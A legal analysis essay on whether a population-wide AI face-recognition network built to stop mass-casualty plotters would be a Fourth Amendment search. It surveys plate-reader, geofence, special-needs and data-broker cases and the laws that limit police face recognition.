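Most American cases about long-term video involve cameras that police fix to utility poles opposite a suspect's home. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), police had used three such cameras to record a house in Illinois for about 18 months. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that this was not a search because the cameras showed only what a passer-by could see and recorded what happened at one address, not everywhere the suspect went. However, the judges were uneasy about where this reasoning could lead as cameras became more common.

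In *United States v. Moore-Bush* (2022), the First Circuit's six judges split evenly on whether officers had conducted a search by filming a house in Massachusetts for eight months. All six agreed that prosecutors could use the evidence, because even the three who found a search thought the officers had acted in good faith.

These cases give the government only limited support. A single camera records a great deal about one place, whereas the network in the test case connects thousands of places and follows each person between them. *Tuggle* relied on that distinction, so a judge could accept its result and still find that using a network to track people is a search.

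*Chatrie* may make it harder to challenge a single camera. If the length of surveillance does not decide whether there is a search, then watching a house with a pole camera is either a search from the first minute or never a search. Few judges would say that a police officer who watches a front door from the pavement for a minute has searched the house.

### Number plates and the Norfolk appeal

Number-plate readers are the best American test of whether *Chatrie* covers camera networks, because police already use them to store and search records of the movements of people they do not suspect. A company called Flock supplies many of the cameras. Sanders (2026) recounts in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that in May 2025 police in Texas searched data from 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they believed had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said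 that officers were worried about her safety.

Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its network of 176 Flock cameras. A federal judge initially let the case proceed because the drivers had plausibly alleged dragnet surveillance of the whole of their movements. The city won on 27 January 2026 because its cameras did not capture the whole of people's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). In the final ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the judge explained that letting the case proceed had not been a verdict on the cameras, and that cities and states may experiment with new policing technologies. The judge also warned that the cameras could violate people's rights in future, according to WHRO's *A federal judge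 ruled Norfolk's Flock surveillance cameras don't invade people's privacy* (2026).

The drivers' lawyers took the case to the Fourth Circuit in April (Soyfer and Frommer, *Opening Brief of Appellants*, 2026), and the appeal was still pending in late November. The privacy group EPIC (2026) supports the drivers, arguing that police can combine plate data with other information to infer who people are. According to Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), the appeal has also revealed that officers recorded improper reasons for searching the database, including a stolen pet and "protestor identification".

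The appeal matters for the test case because the Fourth Circuit must follow *Beautiful Struggle* and *Chatrie*, and the judge in Norfolk ruled before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*. If the appeal judges agree that the tracking is not a search because there are gaps between the cameras, they could still rule that tracking by a network without gaps is a search.

Other federal judges have already applied *Chatrie* to plate readers, with opposite results. On 1 October 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma excluded drug evidence against Melisa Kyle. A deputy had noticed Kyle's Californian plate and found more than 50 sightings of her car in several states over a month. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill considered this unconstitutional without a warrant. The government made the usual argument that the car was on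 public roads, but Hill replied that phones also move through public places where people can see their owners.

In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning, relying on the rule that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. He treated each sighting as a snapshot and refused to speculate about what Flock's cameras might do in the future.

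Lewis's view is closer to most earlier decisions. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio admitted plate-reader evidence about a series of robberies but called the question "close and difficult". According to the case note *N.D.Ohio*, the judge accepted that police might need a warrant if the technology became as powerful as the tracking in *Carpenter*. The Seventh Circuit, which decided *Tuggle*, is due to consider a challenge to plate readers in Illinois (Bilyk, 2026, *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*).

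Judges who side with the police have mostly relied on the large gaps in the data. Kyle's car was recorded 50 times in a month, which is fewer than two sightings a day, compared with 720 a day in *Chatrie*. The gaps would be much smaller in the test case, because someone who passed 50 face-recognition cameras on a normal day would be recorded as often in that day as Kyle's car was in a month. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts's highest court found no search when police used four plate readers on the bridges to Cape Cod, but said that enough cameras in enough places would change the result.

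A government could therefore stay within the law with a patchy surveillance network but lose that legal protection as coverage improved. A system meant to find every mass killer would need coverage with few gaps.

### Two theories of face recognition

In *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment* (2021), the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson separates generalised face surveillance, which scans everyone without suspicion, from identifying or tracking a particular suspect. He concludes that existing Fourth Amendment doctrine does not protect people well enough, so he looks to legislation as well as the courts. He has urged Congress to ban generalised face surveillance in ordinary policing and to require a warrant before police use face recognition on a suspect. The test case involves generalised surveillance, but Ferguson was not writing about preventing mass death.

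In later work on video analytics (software that recognises people, objects and actions in footage), Ferguson argues that courts should not treat such systems like ordinary cameras. Officers once had to watch hours of film to find a man with a red rucksack, but software can index every person and object, letting police search the footage like a database. Ferguson made a similar point about the Oklahoma case when he told Smalley that Hill saw plate readers as a tracking system and "not just a fancy camera". This distinction would also call Bostrom's milder design into question, because software that classifies everyone's behaviour makes it searchable even if it hides their names.

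The mosaic theory, which underlies the opinions of the five justices in *Jones*, holds that many lawful observations can add up to a search. Orin Kerr, another law professor, is a prominent sceptic. He argued in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that courts should examine each step separately, because otherwise they must decide how long surveillance has to last to count as a search, which methods to add together and when the count starts again. On Kerr's approach, filming a face in the street is not a search, and comparing the film with a photograph that the state lawfully holds may not be one either. If neither step is a search, the network carries out no search however many times it repeats them. Kerr has also argued that legislatures can often write better rules for new technology than judges can.

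He accepts that courts should adjust Fourth Amendment rules when technology gives the police much more power, and *Carpenter* can be understood as one such adjustment.

*Chatrie* resolves part of Kerr's practical objection for phones, because if every request for location data is a search, judges do not have to decide how many hours of tracking amount to one. The problem remains for cameras, since it would be absurd to treat every glance at a street camera as a search. A judge could avoid this by distinguishing live viewing from searching stored records. An officer could then watch a station's cameras without a warrant but would need one to look up where a named person had been.

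### The test case, step by step

A court would probably reach different answers for different parts of the test case:

| What the state does | Is it a search? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Films a street | Almost certainly not | People expose themselves to public view, and *Carpenter* left ordinary security cameras alone |
| Matches one live face with a database | Probably not | *Dionisio* and *Knotts*, though no Supreme Court ruling settles it |
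| Looks up two hours of someone's public movements | Uncertain | *Chatrie* rejected a free period, but *Knotts* still covers public roads |
| Looks up weeks of someone's movements | Probably | *Jones*, *Carpenter* and *Beautiful Struggle* |
| Lets AI scan everyone's records without an officer looking | Uncertain | The Supreme Court has not decided when automated scanning is a search |

The last row matters most for finding unknown killers, because the AI has to examine everybody's history before it can flag anyone. Chatrie similarly argued that Google had to search the data of all 500 million users to find the 19 inside the circle, and compared this to opening every safe-deposit box in a bank. The majority did not decide whether he was right, but Gorsuch said that a search of Chatrie's data began when the government made Google look through it at the first stage, before any officer saw a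 result.

If automated scanning counts as a search, the system in the test case would search the whole population every day, and the government would have to show that this was reasonable. If a search begins only when an officer opens a file, the government would have to justify looking at the people the software flags, but not scanning everyone else.

A designer could avoid most of these questions by not keeping movement records. Using cameras that compared live faces with a watchlist and immediately deleted everyone else's template would probably not count as a search under current doctrine. Police could then use them in every American city without a warrant, unless Congress, a state legislature or a city council passed a law against it.

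## Could the United States search everyone without suspicion to prevent a catastrophe?

If American courts decide that the surveillance in the test case is a search, the government must show that the search is reasonable. Since it could not get a warrant, it would need an exception that lets officials search people they do not suspect. Most of those exceptions cover brief or confined searches, such as checking a bag or inspecting a scrapyard.

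### General warrants

The Fourth Amendment was written to prevent general warrants, which were orders to search or arrest that did not name a particular person or place. In 1763 the British government, angered by an issue of a newspaper called *The North Briton*, ordered the arrest of its writers, printers and publishers without naming any of them. Officials arrested 49 people. In the American colonies, customs officers carried documents that let them search any house for smuggled goods. The Amendment prevents such orders by requiring that warrants meet two conditions, probable cause and particularity.

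A three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit applied this history to phones in *United States v. Smith* (King, 2024). The case concerned a gang that attacked a postal driver in Mississippi and took $60,706. Nine months later investigators still had no suspects, so they obtained a geofence warrant, the kind of order for location data that police used in *Chatrie*. Google could not search its records by area, so to find the phones near the post office it had to go through all 592 million accounts with Location History switched on.

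According to the digital-rights group EFF, the judges held that the Amendment "categorically" prohibits such warrants because they allow "general, exploratory rummaging". The warrant specified a place and a time but no user. Prosecutors could still use the evidence because the investigators had relied on the warrant in good faith.

Kerr called the Fifth Circuit's ruling astonishing in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants* (2024). He later argued in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that a geofence warrant is not inherently a general warrant and can be particular enough if it covers a short time and a small area. According to Just Security, the Fifth Circuit's view would seemingly also invalidate orders for every phone that connected to a mast near a murder, or for everyone who searched online for a certain poison.

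The test case would fail on either view. Kerr would require tight limits of time and place, and the test case has neither.

The probable cause requirement alone might not prevent a very large search. A judge must find a "fair probability" that the place searched holds evidence of a crime, and the more people a database covers, the more likely it is to contain something about the culprit. In *Chatrie* the government argued that it had probable cause because Google probably held useful data. A government could make the same argument about a record of everyone's movements. The particularity requirement is therefore very important, because it limits the search even when the database almost certainly contains the evidence.

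In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to apply both requirements to each of the warrant's three stages. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought at least the second and third stages were unlawful because the police chose for themselves whose data to examine more closely. A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. The court has scheduled a hearing, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026), but does not appear to have ruled yet.

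Google has moved Location History onto users' phones and told the justices that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. In the test case, nobody could put the records out of the state's reach in this way, because the state itself would hold them.

### Searches for special needs

Courts allow some searches without a warrant or individual suspicion if they serve "special needs, beyond the normal need for law enforcement". The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) gives several examples, including drug tests for school athletes and for railway workers involved in accidents.

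Judges first identify the programme's primary purpose. If that purpose is ordinary crime control, they normally find the programme unconstitutional. Otherwise, they weigh how serious the problem is and how well the programme deals with it against how much the programme intrudes on people. They use a similar method for roadblocks, which count as seizures because police stop the cars.

In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the justices upheld a checkpoint for drunk drivers because drunk driving killed many thousands of people a year, the stops were short, and officers could not choose whom to stop. Officers stopped all 126 cars that arrived in 75 minutes, for about 25 seconds each, and arrested two drivers. The justices did not require proof that checkpoints work better than patrols.

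In *Edmond*, police in Indianapolis stopped 1,161 vehicles at six roadblocks and walked a drug-sniffing dog around each vehicle. They arrested 104 people, a rate of about 9%, compared with 1.6% in *Sitz*. The justices still ruled against the city, six to three, because the roadblocks' primary purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. The city had stressed the severity of its drug problem, but the majority held that the gravity of a threat cannot by itself determine which methods police may use.

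Justice O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, said the Fourth Amendment "would almost certainly permit" an appropriately tailored roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack (quoted in Media Awareness Project's *Excerpts From Court's Opinion On Roadblocks For Drug Searches*). Her remark was not part of the ruling, because the case did not involve such an attack, but lawyers who defend emergency measures can cite it.

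Under *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004), police may sometimes use a roadblock to investigate a crime. A week after a driver killed a cyclist and fled, officers stopped cars at the same place and time of night, asked whether anyone had seen the accident, and handed out leaflets. The justices accepted this because the police wanted information about someone else's crime, the crime was serious and specific, and each stop lasted only seconds. The test case differs because it treats everyone it scans as a possible culprit and no crime has yet occurred.

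The most useful precedent for a government is *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), from the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, New York's police began searching bags at subway entrances. The judges held that preventing a terrorist attack on the subway is a special need. They did not require intelligence about a particular plot, and they let the police decide whether the searches were likely to work.

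In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for high office to pass a drug test. The state had no evidence of a drug problem among its politicians, and candidates could choose the date of the test, so a drug user could abstain beforehand. The special need used to justify a search without suspicion must therefore be real, not symbolic. But the Court added that where a danger is "substantial and real", blanket searches suited to it may be reasonable, as at airports.

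In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and passed positive results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to get the women into treatment. The justices held that this ultimate aim did not matter because the immediate purpose was to collect evidence for the police, whose threat of arrest would push the women into treatment.

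### The test case and the subway

The New York bag searches make a good comparison, because they are the clearest example of judges accepting suspicionless searches against terrorism.

| Factor | Subway bag searches | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of harm | Many deaths on a crowded train | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Immediacy | No specific plot, but recent attacks on trains abroad and earlier plots in New York | No known plot, and no past attack on this scale by one person |
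| Intrusion | A few seconds' look in a bag, for explosives only | No delay, but a permanent record of each person's movements |
| Officers' discretion | Little: they searched at a fixed rate, such as every tenth passenger | None over whom to scan, but perhaps a great deal over which alerts to pursue |
| Notice | Signs and announcements | Possible through signs and a published law |
| Ability to decline | Passengers could refuse and leave the station | Almost none, except by staying at home |
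| Effectiveness | A search can reveal a bomb, and might deter bombers | Unproven, since a camera cannot see a virus |

The government clearly does better on gravity. It can also make a fair argument about discretion, because a system that scans everyone cannot single anyone out. Chief Justice Rehnquist (2000), dissenting in *Edmond*, defended roadblocks partly because they were brief, standardised and left officers no discretion. The scanning in the test case is also standardised, but it creates a permanent record, and unless someone can explain why the software flagged a person, nobody can check whether it treated people alike.

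Effectiveness is harder to assess. If one person in a million is a plotter, even a perfect detector would have to watch about a million people to find one, whereas the checkpoint in *Sitz* caught two drunk drivers among 126 cars. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because airport officers rarely catch bombers either, and courts still accept airport searches. They do so partly because the searches deter attacks and partly because metal detectors and scanners clearly can find weapons. In the test case, the government would have no record of success to cite, and the cameras would not be looking for a physical object.

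The most important factor may be that people in the test case could not decline to be searched. A passenger who objected to a bag search could walk or take a taxi, and a traveller can usually avoid flying, but someone who objected to the surveillance in the test case would have to stop going outside.

### Is preventing mass death a special need?

The government's best argument starts from airport security. Officers search more than two million passengers on a typical day without suspecting any of them, and the searches have no end date. Courts accept these searches because one hijacked plane can kill thousands of people. The government could argue that if they are reasonable to protect a plane, then watching faces in public is reasonable to protect a whole population, especially as nobody would have to stop, queue or open a bag.

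The government could add that preventing a pandemic is not ordinary law enforcement. Prosecution does little good after an attack has killed millions, and the threat of punishment will not deter an attacker who expects to die. The searches would aim to prevent the attack, much as railway drug tests aim to prevent crashes rather than convict drivers. *MacWade* suggests that the government would not have to wait for evidence of a specific plot.

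One reply is that an airport search looks for a weapon at the entrance to a likely target. If officers find nothing, they let the passenger board, having learned little about that person's life. The surveillance in the test case instead records what everyone does in order to find dangerous people. Its immediate product is a list of names for the police, so it resembles the hospital programme in *Ferguson* more than a metal detector, however good its ultimate aim.

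The airport argument also has no obvious limit. A person preparing a biological weapon will do most of the work indoors, so the same reasoning would support cameras in homes, as in Bostrom's proposal. O'Connor similarly argued in *Edmond* that if police could justify a roadblock by describing its aim broadly enough, they could set one up for almost any purpose.

The reply is stronger against the test case than against a limited programme, because so many of the factors in the test case favour the people under surveillance. Suppose police know that a man has stolen a deadly virus and is heading for Chicago. They could probably run cameras at the city's stations for several days, compare every face with his photograph and delete the images that don't match. Even if a court called this a search, it would be close to the roadblock that O'Connor said the Amendment would allow. Police might also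 be able to look up the man's phone location without a warrant, since the justices in *Chatrie* kept the existing exception for emergencies.

A legislature could improve the test case's chances by forbidding officials to use the system's records for ordinary crime, which would support the claim that the system exists to prevent mass death. The special-needs cases do not require such a ban. In New York, officers who came across drugs while looking for a bomb could arrest the passenger, and O'Connor said that police at a lawful checkpoint may act on what they properly learn there. Without a ban, a system built to prevent pandemics could produce far more arrests for theft than for terrorism, and its opponents would cite the theft arrests as evidence of its real purpose.

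The present Supreme Court might also narrow the exception. Justice Thomas (2000), in another dissent in *Edmond*, doubted that *Sitz* was correct and that the Framers would have considered indiscriminate stops of unsuspected people reasonable. He is still on the Court, but he also joined part of Justice Alito's dissent in *Chatrie*, so he might find that using the cameras is not a search and never reach whether it is reasonable.

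### Laboratories and other closely regulated businesses

A government has a much better legal basis for watching the places that hold dangerous pathogens than for searching everyone. Officials may inspect a "closely regulated" business without a warrant because someone who enters such a trade knows that the state will supervise it.

The main case is *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police visited a Brooklyn scrapyard under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, asked for its licence and records, and found stolen cars. The justices upheld the inspection and set three conditions:

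1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work, for instance because a warning would give owners time to hide things.
3. The law must do the job of a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The Court held, by five votes to four, that hotels are not closely regulated, because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a scrapyard. Other businesses must be able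 to ask a neutral decision-maker to review an official's demand before they are penalised for refusing it.

*Patel* also matters for the test case if the government wants live access to cameras in shops and hotels. The government could not simply threaten to punish owners who refused an officer's demand. The owners could challenge the law itself, without waiting for an officer to misuse it.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether pathogen laboratories are closely regulated, but it would be surprising if they were not. A stolen virus is a far clearer risk to the public than a stolen car. The federal government already supervises these laboratories closely under its select agent rules, named after the official list of dangerous germs and toxins, which includes Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The main duties are:

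- **Registration:** A laboratory may not hold a listed agent without registering with the federal government.
- **Background checks:** The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Federal law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions.
- **Records:** The laboratory must keep an inventory of long-term stocks and record who enters the areas where it keeps listed agents, and when.
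- **Reporting:** It must immediately report any theft, loss or release.
- **Inspection:** Federal officials may inspect the site and copy its records without advance notice.

For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, laboratories must also assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and must keep monitoring those staff afterwards.

These rules fit the three conditions in *Burger* well. The government's interest is extremely strong, and surprise matters because a thief could replace a missing vial before an announced visit. The rules also tell laboratories who may inspect them and what for. Requiring face recognition at the door and cameras over the freezers would extend existing controls, particularly since laboratories already record staff entries.

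Continuous monitoring would still go further than *Burger*. The inspections in that case were occasional visits during business hours and affected the owner's premises and papers more than his employees' bodies. The government could partly justify the extra intrusion by citing *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a railway drug-testing case in which the justices held that workers in an industry heavily regulated for safety can expect less privacy. A court would probably accept cameras in the laboratory but not ones that followed its scientists home.

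The rule is also limited to businesses, so it would not let inspectors enter the home of an amateur biologist, even one who could build a pathogen there with ordinary equipment. It also depends on Congress first creating a detailed system of regulation. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, could become closely regulated if Congress required them to register, screen customers and accept inspections.

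### What police may do when the software flags someone

Even if a court allowed all the scanning, officers would need separate grounds for most of what they did next. American law has three main levels:

| Police action | What they need |
|---|---|
| Talk to the person, who may walk away, or watch them in public for a short time | No suspicion |
| Stop the person briefly, and pat down their clothes if they may be armed | Reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts |
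| Arrest the person, or get a warrant to search their home | Probable cause |

Police can act before an attack because acquiring or possessing a germ for use as a weapon, or attempting or conspiring to do so, is already a federal crime. But they need facts suggesting that a particular person is committing that crime, and an alert may provide very few.

If the software catches every plotter, an alert is correct with probability *p* / (*p* + *f*), where *p* is the share of people who are plotters and *f* is the share who are wrongly flagged. The detector imagined earlier flags a thousand innocent people for each plotter, so its alerts would be correct about 0.1% of the time. If one person in a million is a plotter, the software could wrongly flag at most nine people in a million for an alert to have a one-in-ten chance of being correct. Judges do not put a number on probable cause, but 0.1%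 is far below the fair probability it requires.

*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) suggests how courts might treat an alert. An anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun, and officers searched him and found one. The Supreme Court held that the search was unlawful because the police had no reason to trust the caller, but it left open whether a report of a bomb would need to be as reliable. A government could argue that an alert about a pandemic should also be held to a lower standard, at least for a brief stop. That argument would support questioning a person with a suspicious package, but it would hardly justify stopping people because of their travel patterns if a thousand of them were innocent for each plotter.

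Several courts have considered a simpler software output, a face match used to investigate a past crime. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio after someone tried to cash a fake cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

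The software had also matched the suspect's picture to a second man's Facebook profile, according to Uniting Now's account of the lawsuit, *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (2026). The complaint does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. Meredith thought there was good reason to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. Under that reasoning, police who acted on an alert in the test case would have to tell a judge where the name came from and how uncertain it was, which would be difficult if the government kept the software secret.

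The ruling came early in the case, so Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's decision. But the ruling is not isolated. According to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*, an Ohio judge held in a murder case that matches from the company Clearview did not amount to probable cause. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the arresting officer in a Nevada case testified that a face match needed corroboration and that he had none. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* counts at least 14 people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after relying on false matches.

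Corroboration can be weak, however. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking after face recognition produced her name and the victim picked her photograph from a line-up. A federal judge ruled against her in August 2025, and her lawyer planned to appeal, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The line-up added less than it seemed to, because software that looks for similar faces tends to produce someone who resembles the culprit, and a witness may then mistake that person for the culprit too.

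To corroborate a prediction of mass murder, officers would have to find independent evidence of preparation, such as a missing sample or an order for dangerous genetic material. They could not use a line-up, because there would be no crime yet and so no witnesses. They could use an alert to decide where to start looking, and they would need no suspicion to check public records or ask the person questions.

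Police may also be able to stop a flagged driver without having to justify the alert. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that officers who see a traffic offence may stop the car whatever their real motive. An officer who wanted to question someone flagged by software could therefore follow the car and stop it when the driver failed to signal a turn. *Probable cause* (Cushing, 2026) describes a report that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of a specific crime.

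## Which kinds of US surveillance escape constitutional control?

A government that expected to lose a Fourth Amendment challenge to the test case could try to avoid one. It could buy records instead of demanding them, rely on privately owned cameras, describe the work as foreign intelligence, or keep the system so secret that nobody could prove it had affected them. American agencies already do several of these things on a smaller scale.

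### Buying data

Many phone apps record where their users go and pass the data to brokers, who sell it to advertisers and government agencies. A 1986 law bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to the government, but it does not cover data brokers, which barely existed at the time. Phone and internet companies can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can resell it to the government, according to *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026), a brief from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that supports reform.

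The FBI, the tax authorities and parts of the defence and homeland security departments have reportedly bought location data. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) recently bought access to the location records of hundreds of millions of people. The defence department bought data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users worldwide.

Agencies also buy ready-made profiles. *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), a letter from EPIC and other groups, objects to ICE's contract for CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters product that combines addresses, phone and utility records, number-plate sightings, social media activity and locations. Police can pay Clearview AI to search for faces in the billions of photographs it has copied from websites. An officer uploads a picture and receives links to pages that show a similar face. The EU AI Act bans using AI to build such a database by untargeted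 scraping, but no US federal law does.

Government lawyers interpret *Carpenter* as applying only when the state compels a company to hand over records. *Chatrie* does not settle whether purchases are also covered, because the police in that case also used a compulsory order, and Just Security notes that the ruling does not address purchases. The government can argue that officials may buy what anyone else may buy, and that a willing seller has not been searched.

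Opponents can reply that the privacy at stake in both cases belonged to the phone's user, not the company, and that selling the data exposes the user's movements as much as handing it over under a court order. This is a good argument, but a court would still have to decide whether people can reasonably expect privacy in data that is already on the market. Justice Gorsuch's property theory might not help them either, if users agreed to terms that let the app sell their data.

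The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close much of this gap by barring law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying location data, protected communications data and information that brokers obtained through illegitimate scraping. Agencies could still get the data with a warrant, court order or subpoena where the law allows. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2024, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, but it did not become law. Its current version is part of the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in March 2026 and which Congress has not passed.

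Opponents of the bill say it would endanger public safety and that China could still buy the data. The Brennan Center replies that police managed with warrants and subpoenas until recently, and that only the government can arrest, deport or imprison people based on what it buys.

Until Congress or the Supreme Court acts, the government could assemble much of the test case's movement record from broker data, without putting up a camera. The data often lack names, but a phone's overnight location usually identifies its owner. The record would have gaps, because a careful plotter could leave the phone at home. The government might have years to use the record before losing in court, since the Supreme Court decided both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* about seven years after the searches.

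### Private cameras that alert the police

Project NOLA, a private non-profit, has run live face recognition for the police in New Orleans. *Taking Down Project NOLA*, an article by Green in a student law journal, reports that the organisation has 5,000 cameras in the city and that its network includes more than 200 that recognise faces. Until April 2025, its software automatically sent officers the names and live locations of suspected matches. Project NOLA says the network has contributed to at least 34 arrests since 2023, but in most of these cases police did not disclose that they had relied on face recognition.

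The city's 2022 ordinance allows police to use face recognition to look for particular suspects in violent crimes, but not to scan crowds for anyone on a list. The police chief suspended the automatic alerts in 2025 while the department checked whether they were lawful.

The Fourth Amendment restricts private parties only when they act as agents of the state. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the Amendment did not apply to the employees' search, and that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen. Courts usually ask whether officials encouraged the private search or knowingly went along with it, and whether the private party wanted to help the police or had its own reasons.

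A private party can be the government's agent even if no law forces it to act. In *Skinner*, railway companies could choose whether to run some of the drug tests, but the justices still treated those tests as government action because the government had strongly encouraged them and wanted to share the results.

A shop that scans for shoplifters has its own reason to do so, whereas Project NOLA exists to help fight crime. Officers also received its alerts through an app, so people it scanned could make a good case that it was then acting for the police. The case would be weaker against an organisation that chose for itself whom to look for and occasionally phoned in a tip.

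Even if Project NOLA was an agent of the state, the Fourth Amendment would limit its surveillance only if a court found that the surveillance was a search. Green argues that a court should, because face recognition is as revealing, comprehensive and hard to avoid as the phone tracking in *Carpenter*. But Project NOLA's face-recognition cameras may leave gaps in coverage like those that led a court to rule for Norfolk.

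Police action after a private match is easier to challenge, because the Fourth Amendment clearly covers arrests. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project have taken up the case of Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested after a casino's face-recognition system matched him.

A government could use this gap by asking shops, landlords and railway companies to run the test case's software and report only the alerts. That might work if each company chose its own methods. But a system meant to catch every plotter would need common software, a shared database and nearly complete coverage. If the government organised all that, a court would almost certainly treat the companies as government agents.

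### Face scans by immigration officers

In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that ICE officers were using an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases containing about 200 million images for a name, nationality and immigration status. According to an internal document that the site later published, people may not refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs, including those of American citizens, for 15 years.

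Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, said ICE had told him that officers could treat a match from its app as definitive and disregard a birth certificate showing that the person was American. But in one Oregon case, the app gave two different names for the same woman.

Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 over its immigration operations, including the scans. They alleged that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. An ACLU lawsuit in Minnesota that month alleged that officers seized an American citizen in the street and insisted on scanning his face, although he had offered identification. These lawsuits also challenge the stops and the department's legal authority, so judges could decide them without ruling on whether a face scan is a search.

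The government would probably compare a scan to asking for a name. In *Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a state may require people to identify themselves during a lawful stop. That comparison works only if officers had reasonable suspicion for the stop. If they photograph someone from across the street without stopping them, there may be no seizure to challenge, and the Supreme Court has not ruled that matching the photograph is a search.

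Mobile Fortify therefore carries out one step of the test case, identifying a stranger in public from a huge database. The main differences are that an officer chooses each face and that the app does not use a network of fixed cameras. Running the same software on street cameras would remove the officer's choice, but under current doctrine it would not clearly make each match a Fourth Amendment search.

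### State and city laws

The United States has no general federal law on police face recognition. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies may do with records about citizens and permanent residents, but it lets them exempt many law-enforcement files from its main requirements. Most specific limits come from states and cities:

| Law | What it requires | Main gap for the test case |
|---|---|---|
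| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Private companies must get written consent before collecting face templates | Exempts state and local agencies, and their contractors when working for them |
| Washington State's face-recognition law (2020) | State and local agencies need a warrant for live identification or persistent tracking, with exceptions for emergencies and missing persons | Does not bind federal agencies |
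| San Francisco's ordinance (2019) | City departments, including the police, may not use face recognition, with narrow exceptions | Does not bind federal agencies |

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is powerful against companies because people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under the act by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses nationwide. It also agreed not to serve Illinois's state and local police for five years. It could still sell to federal agencies under the settlement.

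Washington's law comes closest to forbidding the test case, because no judge could issue a proper warrant for the continuous identification of everyone. But a state cannot control how federal officers do their work, so a federal agency could run its own cameras in Seattle. The agency would find it harder to use the city's cameras and police, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order state officials to carry out a federal programme.

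### Foreign intelligence

American law has no equivalent of the AI Act's national security exclusion. In 1969 prosecutors charged three men over the bombing of a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, the year before. The Attorney General had approved wiretaps without a warrant, and the government argued that judges were not suited to assessing threats to domestic security. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called the *Keith* case after the trial judge, Damon Keith. The government therefore cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment just by calling a case a matter of national security.

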